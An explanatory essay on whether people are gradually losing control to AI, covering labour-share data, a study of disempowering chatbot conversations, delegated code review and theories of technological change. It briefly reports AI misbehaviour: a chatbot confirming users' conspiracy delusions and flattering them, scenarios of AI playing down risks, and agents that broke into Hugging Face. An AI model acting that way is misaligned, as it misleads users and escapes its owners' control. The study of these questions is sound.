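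People also fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of a similar conflict in hunger strikes against AI, attempts to poison training data, and the American screenwriters' demands for rules on AI in 2023. He imagines a society split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Private life could also divide people, if some grow attached to AI companions while others feel that AI restricts their freedom and rebel.

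Countries might also take different paths. The European Union has strong worker protections and stricter AI laws, the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as when Britain set the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", which is how *Gradual Disempowerment* describes it.

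He proposes that a "social singularity" could come first, when the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI provokes a reaction large enough to change how people develop, use or govern it. Predictions of disempowerment could then help to prevent it.

The critique is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to resist, but they think those who resist will lose to competitors who automate, and that AI could help states stop unrest before it spreads. They propose taxes on AI revenue and rules requiring human oversight, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind. However, they do not show how strong this competition would be, or that it would defeat resistance everywhere. The American votes against data centres in November 2026 show that people can organise against AI projects even where the industry has far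 more money.

Jedlička's examples do not show that resistance would succeed either. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. By then it could be too late, since strikers have power only while employers need them. A social singularity would therefore help most if it came while institutions still needed human work, though people would have less evidence of harm at that stage.

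### Would honest advisers be enough?

Suppose researchers solve alignment and anyone can consult a truthful AI adviser more capable than any human expert. Davidson doubts that everyone could then lose control. Presidents and the heads of the leading AI companies would want truthful advice, and their AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements.

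He guesses that a future in which all people lose control despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Critch is much more pessimistic. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result.

Good advice helps most when people make mistakes out of ignorance. In the two-developer game, though, both developers could know exactly how dangerous the race was and still race, because neither trusted the other to slow down. AI advisers might help them design inspections and build that trust. Mowshowitz is sceptical, arguing that if people cannot agree to pause AI development, they will find it much harder to agree not to use AI, since that would involve nearly every company and government.

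An adviser also cannot give people leverage. It could tell an unemployed worker which policy would help her, but if the government ignored her, she could not put pressure on it by going on strike. Directors can face a similar problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by a careers advice organisation, a company's board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI systems had a far better business strategy. The AI systems have worked as the company intended, but the directors can no longer choose another goal without investors punishing them.

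People can hand over decisions without losing control, and Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let aligned AI make decisions that people make badly. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI might be happy, and worries mainly that people will hand over control unintentionally. Whether people have lost control depends largely on whether they could take a decision back without too much harm.

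People would also have to want honest advice. In the most convincing version of the threat Davidson could construct, about twenty frontier companies in several rival blocs compete for customers, and the AI they sell flatters people and plays down the risks. Users come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. People who invest sensibly keep some control for a while, but they have to use misaligned AI to keep their share, and they are a shrinking minority. The AI systems in this scenario do not seek power, but they are not fully aligned with their users. Davidson suspects that this partial alignment would not last, because people would use millions of AI systems to improve alignment.

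He also expects that gradual change would give people time to understand the problem and respond. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions which leave hard decisions to AI will lose the experts and skills needed to take those decisions back. Its evidence is a simulation rather than data from real institutions, but the concern is reasonable, since people do forget skills they stop using.

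Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests and keep pace with automated competitors. Institutions would be most likely to listen to these delegates if people introduced them while the institutions still needed human work.

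## Is human influence already shrinking?

If people are gradually losing influence to AI, some changes should be visible. Employers would need fewer people and spend a smaller share of their income on wages. Organisations would pass decisions to AI and stop checking them, users would rely on chatbots to judge what is true or right, and governments would take less notice of citizens. All of these can also happen for reasons unrelated to AI, so it also matters whether AI caused them.

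### Workers' share of income

The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. In the United States it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, while a record share went to profits.

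Most of the decline came too early for generative AI to have caused it. The share stayed near 63% for much of the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, and ChatGPT was not released until late 2022. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that labour's share of world income also fell, by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and then stayed flat.

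Economists often attribute the long decline in the US labor share to earlier technology, to "superstar" firms that earn a great deal with relatively few workers, and to rising markups, the margin firms add to their costs when setting prices. They disagree about how much AI has added. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues in Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the decline largely predate the AI boom. S&P Global (2026) calls AI a leading contributor since the pandemic but accepts that the causes are uncertain and probably multiple.

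AI could also lower the share without doing anyone's job. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, points out that money now goes into data centres, which employ very few people, instead of into houses and factories. This reduces demand for labour, which he expects to slow wage growth but probably not cause mass unemployment. The effect should fade if the building boom ends, so it differs from gradual disempowerment.

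The share is also falling slowly compared with the drop their argument would eventually require. It was 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, a fall of a little under one percentage point, according to preliminary figures in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. At that pace it would take more than fifty years to reach 6%, the workers' share in the invented example of an automated economy. Anyone who expects disempowerment sooner must expect the fall to speed up a great deal.

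Not many people have lost their jobs to AI so far, either. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in July that there was little evidence of economy-wide displacement, though AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations (*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, 2026). In November he still saw "relatively little displacement", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), but spoke of signs that AI was substituting for less experienced workers in some sectors. Hiring fewer beginners would barely affect total employment at first, but it could eventually leave fewer people with the experience to check what AI does.

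Income is an imperfect measure of influence. A firm that pays only a third of its income in wages may still be unable to operate without its staff. And when income moves from wages to capital, it goes to the people who own the capital. According to figures Barr cites, the richest tenth of American households hold 59% of the country's wealth and the poorest half less than 3%. So far, the falling labour share is better evidence that economic power is becoming concentrated among fewer people than that people as a whole are losing it.

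### What people ask chatbots to decide

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million individual consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and a third author, Raymond Douglas, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment for her that does not express her view. Losing a skill does not in itself count as disempowerment, since someone who relies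 on GPS and cannot navigate by the stars can still go where she wants.

A transcript rarely reveals what the user values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could have such an effect. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

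| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The chatbot confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly lets the chatbot settle what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

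Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

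In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users "CONFIRMED" when they described conspiracies against them by relatives or intelligence services. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. It distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already thought, and less often by inventing facts.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and later said "it wasn't me". They found signs of users adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taking distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

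The 8% is less certain than it looks because the ratings behind it are rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If Claude rated a conversation moderate and a person rated it mild, they would still count as agreeing.

A bigger limitation is the lack of a comparison group. A person who asks Claude what to text her boyfriend might otherwise have asked a friend with worse judgement. The rates also leave out benefits, such as Claude correcting false beliefs. So they cannot show whether chatbots make people better or worse at judging for themselves overall. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish what they measured from the more permanent and structural loss described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

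Their most worrying result for the long run is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use people's preferences to train their models, often through a preference model, which predicts the answers people will favour. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. Competition for users could therefore spread such answers even if no company wants to weaken its customers' judgement. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who sends in ratings may also have changed.

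### Work that people hand over

By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI developers. Whether people still control that code depends partly on how carefully they review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

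That is good news about quality, but it doesn't settle whether human control has shrunk. With twice as many changes to check, the firm's reviewers must have spent more time reviewing, spent less time on each change, or left some of the checking to AI. The reversal rate would not show which, and it leaves out flaws that nobody has noticed.

Economists have begun to hand research work to AI too. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) examined the acknowledgements in 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The share thanking a human research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after it. About one recent paper in twenty discloses AI use, but outside the bureau's series on methods, the decline in thanks did not occur among those papers. Custom also affects whom authors thank, and papers come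 out well after the work is done, so this is weak evidence that AI is replacing human assistants.

The way Wallsten carried out the study is more informative. Claude did the research under his direction, and ChatGPT did an important part of the checking by independently replicating it. Wallsten still chose the question, could have changed it, and takes sole responsibility for any errors, so he remained in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. A busier or less careful author could use the same arrangement and have very little control.

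Handing more work to AI has not yet produced a proportionate increase in useful output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise proportionately. Other steps, such as deciding what to build and testing it, seem to limit releases. People who still do those steps keep the implicit influence that comes from being needed.

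The gap is wider across the whole economy. In one experiment that Barr describes, professionals finished writing tasks in 40% less time with AI and did them better. But in November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those figures cover gains from spending on AI and exclude any from using it at work.

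Official statistics fit his view. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Productivity then rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

These modest effects are good evidence that AI has not yet pushed people out of the economy, but weaker evidence about government, because officials could defer to AI without producing more. Sharma and colleagues mention that British MPs appear to use chatbots to help write speeches, though a chatbot-drafted speech may still express the MP's own opinion. Whether governments do what citizens want is a better test, and American voters could still block data centres in November 2026.

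### Telling the forecasts apart

Kulveit and colleagues' forecast concerns AI that can do nearly all human work better or more cheaply than people. What happened by 2026 roughly fits both the view that such AI is coming and will disempower people and the view that AI will remain a useful tool. The labour share fell slowly, beginners had fewer openings, and there was far more code but little extra output.

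Evidence favours one forecast over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose someone gives disempowerment a 20% chance and thinks the 2026 data are 1.2 times as likely if that forecast is right as if it is wrong. The odds then rise from 1:4 to 1.2:4, a probability of about 23%. Even rising wages would not change the odds much, because wages could rise before a collapse.

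Human influence could also shrink abruptly. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and a person must do the rest, the employer still needs that person and has to listen to her. Once AI can do the last tenth, the employer no longer has that reason to listen. Measurements taken before that point would look much the same whether or not AI ever reached it.

Some measurements would better distinguish the two forecasts. If AI is replacing people, pay and employment should fall among experienced workers in occupations whose tasks AI does best, in many industries at once, while output in those industries grows. If Krugman's effect is the main one, the losses should appear in construction and manufacturing, and should ease when investment in data centres slows.

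Employers could test their dependence on AI by switching it off for a day and recording which decisions their staff can still make. They could also insert deliberate errors into AI's work and count how many the human reviewers catch. If reviewers approve nearly everything, including the errors, the company's human review is only nominal. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen group of volunteers to use chatbots less, then compare their beliefs and regrets with those of the other volunteers a few years later.

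If a government came to collect much more of its revenue from AI companies and much less from wages, but its policies still followed public opinion as closely as before, that would count against the forecast. Strikes offer a similar test. If employers had AI that could do their workers' jobs and strikers still won concessions as often as they used to, Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain where the strikers' influence came from.

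## Has anyone ever controlled technological change?

People who fear that humans are losing control to AI assume that humans had some control over technology before. Writers were disputing this long before AI. Some think that whoever owns a technology controls it, and others that whole societies shape technology to suit themselves. More pessimistic writers think technology follows its own course, and a few doubt that anyone has ever controlled it.

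### Owners, and the people on the receiving end

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) calls AI a computer program like any other, "owned by people and controlled by people". His best argument is that AI has not gone through the billions of years of evolution that prepared animals to fight for survival, so it is no more likely than a toaster to develop goals of its own. He also asks people who fear that it will what observation would prove them wrong.

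But a program doesn't need motives in Andreessen's sense to do things its owner never chose. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the two Amazon booksellers owned their pricing programs. A court can hold owners responsible for what their programs do, but owning a program does not guarantee control over it.

Andreessen's account of politics fits badly with his confidence. He writes that after the 2008 financial crisis, sincere reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the banks captured the reform and are now much larger. People wrote the resulting law and people apply it, yet by his account the reformers got the opposite of what they wanted.

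Andreessen's essay predicts that AI advisers will reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in critical notes on the essay, replies that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that advanced AI would help them do it. Even perfectly obedient machines would therefore be dangerous to anyone their owners wanted to harm.

C. S. Lewis had turned this worry into a general theory in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the tool. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. A person can pay to use an aeroplane or a radio, but the owner may refuse to sell, and the same inventions make that person a target for bombs and propaganda. People already alive use contraception to decide whether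 others will exist.

Lewis then argued that each generation limits the choices of the next. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through eugenics and scientific education, later generations might have wonderful machines but would be weaker, because their ancestors would have decided how they would use them. Within that one generation, a small group of "Conditioners" would rule everyone else. To choose what humanity should value, the Conditioners would have to set aside the values they had inherited, leaving only their impulses to guide them. Because impulses come from nature, Lewis concluded that humanity's final conquest of nature would leave nature in control of humanity.

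Lewis's rulers could achieve almost any goal but would have no good reason to choose one over another. This adds to the fear of an AI-enabled coup, because even the rulers would not be fully in control.

Lewis assumed, however, that power stays with the people who first hold it. Radios and contraceptives became cheap, and contraception gave many women more say over their own lives. Open-weight models are spreading AI in a similar way. People who reject one inherited value also usually keep others, so the Conditioners might be guided by more than impulse. Lewis could answer that people who owned radios still did not own the transmitters.

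### When the means choose the ends

Unlike Lewis, who imagined a group that starts out in charge, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought modern societies had no such group. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about "technique", his term for any method, in any field, that people have rationally worked out to be the most efficient. Technique includes machines, but also assembly lines, advertising campaigns and training programmes for athletes.

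In Ellul's account, technique advances because people choose whichever method works better. Once they can measure the difference, they have little left to decide, and a manager who picks the worse method usually cannot justify it. Each improvement makes others possible and causes problems that seem to need still more technique. Millions of people make these small decisions without anyone deciding where they lead. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studied this dispute before moving to Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that the people Ellul describes do make choices, but under pressure from the demands of their situation.

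Ellul used police work as one of his examples. A government that wants only to catch criminals can't tell in advance who will commit a crime, so its surest method is to know what everyone is doing. Each step towards watching the whole population makes the police better at catching criminals. Ellul thought a country could arrive at total surveillance this way without any ruler having wanted it.

Ellul did not think that material benefits made up for the loss of freedom. In an essay for Palladium magazine, the investor Evan Zimmerman (2026) quotes Ellul's view that it is "of no real importance" whether people reach the moon or cure disease with antibiotics, since truth and freedom are higher goals. Zimmerman suggests that Ellul's most famous intellectual heir was Theodore Kaczynski, whose passage about machines and elites had impressed Bill Joy.

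The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed the argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their goals to suit the means they have. An organisation builds a large technical system for some purpose, and the system needs steady supplies, steady demand and friendly regulators. To secure them, the organisation influences the agencies that are supposed to oversee it, encourages demand for what the system provides, and looks for a new mission when the old one is finished. Eventually it may value a goal mainly because pursuing it keeps the system running.

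The same could happen to an AI company with good intentions. It might build advanced models to study their dangers, then have to sell as much AI as possible to pay for the computing, without anyone ever deciding that sales mattered more than safety.

Critics of Ellul and Winner asked what was driving technological change. In Dafoe's summary of their complaint, anyone who looks closely at a decision about technology finds people with interests and ideas, and never sees "the machine in the room". Another objection is political. Citizens who believe that a technology is unavoidable may stop asking for a say in it, which suits the people building it. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars widely recognise this antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, the family of views to which Ellul's belongs. That is a good reason to examine such beliefs closely, but it does not show that they are false.

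### How cyclists shaped the bicycle

From the 1980s, many sociologists and historians tried to show in detail how people shape technology, an approach known as social constructivism. The best-known example is Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of the bicycle.

A typical bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to an enormous front wheel. A bigger wheel took the rider further with each turn of the pedals, but it also meant a longer fall. Athletic young men liked the danger because it let them show off, while many women and older men thought the bicycle was unsafe. Designers therefore had several problems to solve at once, and they tried tricycles, smaller wheels and chain drives.

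John Dunlop designed his air-filled tyre of 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not much mind vibration, and at first they found the tyre ridiculous. When riders on air tyres began to beat them, they came to see it as a way to go faster and adopted it. By the end of the 1890s, the low bicycle with a chain and air tyres had become standard.

Pinch and Bijker concluded that no bicycle design was simply the best, because each group had its own idea of what a bicycle was for. The design settled only when enough groups thought it solved their problem. In hindsight, the bicycle's development looks like a straight line of improvement because the losing designs have disappeared.

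However, competition on the racetrack drove much of this change. The racers changed their minds about the tyres because they were losing. Case studies like this one also explain why the bicycle took a particular form better than they explain why transport in general kept getting faster, which is the kind of trend that interests Dafoe. Winner later added that the method follows the groups who helped shape a design and tends to miss the people who weren't consulted.

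### An open door

The historian Alex Roland argues that people have a choice even about weapons, the case in which they most often claim to have none. In his book *War and Technology* (2016), as Jedlička recounts, he compares a new technology to an open door. People open the door by inventing something, and people then decide whether to go through it. In modern times, those who want to go through may hire others to open the door, as governments do when they pay for weapons research. The two groups then come to depend on each other. In *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020), Roland concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic.

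The image is useful because it separates knowing how to build a weapon from deciding to build it. But the people who invent a weapon may badly misjudge its effects. Roland (2009), in the essay *War and Technology* (not the later book of the same title), notes that many inventors, including Alfred Nobel, thought they could end or at least restrain war by inventing a weapon too horrible to use.

Dafoe accepts that technology merely opens the door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Roland could rightly reply that people under this pressure still have a choice, but they have very little control if the alternative is conquest or poverty.

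### Was anybody ever in charge?

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward Ashford Lee argues that people never had control of technology, so they are not losing it.

For most of his forty-year career, Lee believed that the software he wrote was his own creation. He now thinks that the programming languages, libraries and tools he inherited from earlier engineers shaped it more than his decisions did. After release, its success depended at least as much on the surrounding culture as on its design. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who argued that Brittany's boat builders copy existing fishing boats, and a very bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee says that engineers similarly supply the mutations in technology but do not decide which ones survive.

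*Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) argues that even if every design decision were ethical, we would have little protection against bad outcomes. Lee thinks privacy laws have largely failed because they tried to change companies, while users kept giving up their privacy even when told what would happen to their data. He still sees a role for incentives, penalties and public education, and says that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker.

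The supertanker comparison undermines Lee's conclusion. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a captain who turns a ship with small nudges controls it as long as it reliably goes where she wants. Lee makes a good case that nobody designs the course of technology from above. Whether anyone controls it less directly depends on how well the nudges work, and the example of privacy law is not encouraging.

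The economist Robin Hanson writes in *No One Rules The World* that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, regardless of what everyone else thought. When he describes a strange future, audiences often object that it could not happen because most people would not want it. Hanson replies that they are treating social outcomes as an average of what everyone wants, when people mostly act locally for local ends and the combined result may be one that most of them dislike. Preventing such results, he argues, takes large organisations, which are often weak, expensive and out of control themselves.

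Hanson applied this to AI in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023). He assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. Even without advanced AI, people might live to see descendants who were more powerful than them and had values they found alien. In that case, AI could not deprive them of a future that shared their values, because they would not have had one anyway.

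In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarizes Hanson as holding that values changed mainly through competition, chance and economic change, and much less through people reasoning about what to value. Carlsmith finds this one of the more interesting parts of Hanson's case.

Yet Hanson also gives evidence that the public can reject a technology. In the same essay, he writes that about fifty years ago the public thought it could foresee a future of nuclear energy and "basically voted no", and he worries that it will do the same to AI. A public that can stop a technology has some control over it, even if it cannot choose what comes instead. Hanson would prefer people not to use that power. He thinks that if change has been good on the whole, this is partly because people did not foresee it.

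Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI accepts much of the history but tries to specify what people could lose. In a forum post, *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, he observes that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery and stricter social hierarchies would become common. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong. But people also care about their own lives. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have only slightly less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have much less control over their own lives.

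Garfinkel also expects human biology to keep human values within some bounds that need not apply to AI. A reader of his post adds that people who have never controlled their future may still have the potential to do so, and that misaligned AI could destroy that potential. Someone born in prison has never been free, but she still loses something if a judge cancels her release. This is a good answer to the claim that there is nothing to lose, but it assumes that people could one day coordinate well enough to choose their future, which Hanson gives reasons to doubt. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on the forces that shape history, takes the middle view that people today cannot coordinate well enough to fully choose their path, but can foresee enough of it that they may be able to influence it.

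### The artificial agents people already live with

The political scientist David Runciman thinks that people have handed over control once before. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) treats states and corporations as artificial agents, robots of a kind that people began building a few hundred years ago and that "need never die" (RCW Literary Agency). A state consists of people, but it can act "in its own right" (quoted in a sceptical review, New Statesman, 2023). For example, it can take on debts that it still owes after every official who approved them has died.

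This view makes Andreessen's answer look incomplete, because the owners of the most advanced AI are mostly corporations, and perhaps no single person can steer a corporation. According to a summary by InkWell Management, Runciman expects the future to depend more on how states, corporations and thinking machines interact than on individuals' own dealings with AI. His comparison is also somewhat encouraging, because people have learned to restrain states with elections, courts and constitutions, although it took centuries and often failed.

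But states and corporations have always had to act through people, who could refuse, as two officials did in the Saturday Night Massacre. If AI did those people's work, this limit on institutions would weaken.

### What determinists actually claim

Dafoe wanted to explain long trends in history. He began his doctorate in a Cornell department known for social constructivism, where he heard that technological determinism was a straw man, described only by its critics. His own answer, developed in the 2010s, starts by separating several claims that people often group under that name.

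| Claim | Example | Who or what shapes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People build their political aims into objects, which then influence how others behave | The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot | Whoever builds the object |
| Systems become hard to change once people have invested in them | American cities spread out to suit cars | Earlier generations' investments |
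| New technologies have effects that nobody foresaw | Winner's society adrift on a "sea of unintended consequences" | No one |
| Some inventions have to wait for others | Neural networks needed cheap computing power | What is technically possible |
| Technology as a whole becomes more capable over the long run | Transport gets faster and buildings get taller | Competition, in Dafoe's view |

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. Dafoe himself thinks people exaggerate how much early investments matter. Perhaps electric cars could have won a century ago if companies had spent more on them, but he suspects that costs and benefits would usually have led back to the same path.

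He is more confident that many inventions have a natural window. Researchers had the basic methods for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could run the experiments, so the breakthrough was unlikely to come much later. Individual researchers may affect who makes a discovery, but they have much less influence over the decade in which it happens.

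### Why the answer changes with scale

Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions varied with their methods. Those who studied particular decisions tended to conclude that individuals and ideas mattered most, while those who studied whole centuries tended to find that technology had a direction that individuals hardly affected. He thinks both can be right about the scale they study.

He uses the analogy of a science of water, in which some researchers study how wind makes ripples and others throw stones and watch the waves. Then someone who has travelled the world reports that the water is highest whenever the moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss her just because she cannot say how the moon could move water, though she still owes them an explanation.

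Dafoe wants to explain patterns such as the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip and the economic recovery of Germany and Japan, which returned to their pre-war growth paths within about a decade of the Second World War. The idea that history is simply the sum of everyone's efforts implies that people wanted these results, so it is a poor explanation of trends that made people worse off. For instance, there is evidence that the typical person's health and welfare declined after farming spread and remained lower for thousands of years.

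### How competition could set a direction

Dafoe argues that military and economic competition selects some ways of living over others. A group can ignore a new technology as long as no other group gains an advantage by using it. Once another group does, the first must adopt it too or gradually lose resources to its rival.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Ten societies of equal size each choose whether to adopt a technology that most of their people dislike. Nine refuse and grow by 2% a year, while one accepts and grows by 3%. After about 225 years, the one that accepted is as large as the other nine combined, although nobody in the nine has changed their mind. If it grows by 6% a year instead, this takes about 57 years.

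In practice, the nine would probably not wait that long. The growing society could outbid them for raw materials or build a larger army, so they might adopt the technology to protect themselves. All ten would then have a technology that most people in each had disliked. Lee does not explain what plays the sea's role for technologies other than boats. Dafoe's answer is mostly competition between groups.

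Dafoe imagines several layers of selection. An artist can make whatever she likes until she needs money to spread her work. A way of living can suit a people well until they run short of resources or meet a stronger neighbour. A civilisation that has beaten all its rivals may still fail by ruining its environment. Ideas and local culture, which constructivists study, determine a great deal within these limits.

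Competition can also shape decisions without anyone losing. Aircraft designers can reject a bad wing by testing it in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane. Similarly, governments and companies imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and change course in advance. This could explain why wars are rare but the fear of losing one influences so many decisions.

Dafoe's theory is hard to test because it includes pressure that governments only anticipate. If a government buys a new weapon, Dafoe can say it expected pressure from rivals, while a constructivist can say its leaders believed in military greatness. Dafoe acknowledges this difficulty, so his main case is one where the outside pressure changed suddenly, when American warships reached a Japan that had turned away from firearms.

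His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it is hard to believe that it plans its cities or housing for fear of invasion. Dafoe thinks that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politics, but he agreed that military competition has declined a lot. If so, rich and secure countries should have more freedom to refuse a technology than poor or threatened ones.

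Zimmerman mentions that the biologist Jerry Coyne objected to a different evolutionary theory of technology on the grounds that real evolution depends heavily on chance. The objection also applies to Dafoe's theory. Competition can select only among the options that people have tried, so it might favour faster transport without determining whether people travel by car or train.

The theory is also convenient for companies that say competition forces them to build AI quickly. Dafoe directed frontier safety and governance at one of them, Google DeepMind, when he explained the theory to 80,000 Hours, but he had developed it years before he joined. Even if the theory is right, companies might be able to escape this pressure. In the example, one society gains an advantage only because the other nine cannot stop it. If all ten could agree to refuse and check that the others kept their word, the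 pressure would disappear, as it would for AI developers who could verify a joint slowdown.

### Changing the order of inventions

Even without such an agreement, people might influence which technologies come first. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt. If someone had invented it before the car, drivers would not have had to wait decades for it. Much AI safety research rests on the same hope, that extra effort now will produce safeguards before the systems that need them.

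Dafoe considers this idea very important but difficult to carry out. A person must first find two paths that are both technically feasible, and anyone who can reliably do that could make a fortune in business. They must then predict which path will turn out better, taking into account the later inventions each makes possible. People often fail to foresee even a technology's direct effects.

Zimmerman is more hopeful. He argues that technology keeps people's fate in their own hands because they can always build something new, and that if they become cogs in a machine, they can build another. But selection would apply to that machine too. A safer alternative that costs much more will spread only if people also find a way to pay for it or to restrain those who refuse it. Seatbelts are one of the easier cases because they add little to the price of a car and don't slow it down.

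## Have societies ever turned down a powerful technology?

Dafoe thinks people might sometimes change the order in which technologies arrive. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, think people have much less influence. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. They write that AI agents able to do entire jobs "will inevitably be created", and that the only real choice is therefore whether to hasten them or wait for someone else to build them.

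The three founded Mechanize, a company that makes practice tasks on which AI developers train coding agents, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) describes the company's potential market as all the wages in the world, about $60 trillion a year. In August 2026, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and license its technology, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Google had completed the hiring deal by September, and Besiroglu had already joined Google DeepMind, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026). The founders' commercial interest is a reason to check their examples, though it does not make their argument wrong.

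The essay makes three claims without separating them. The first is that people will eventually build AI that can do every job. The second is that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. The third is that the AI will replace workers, not just assist them. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

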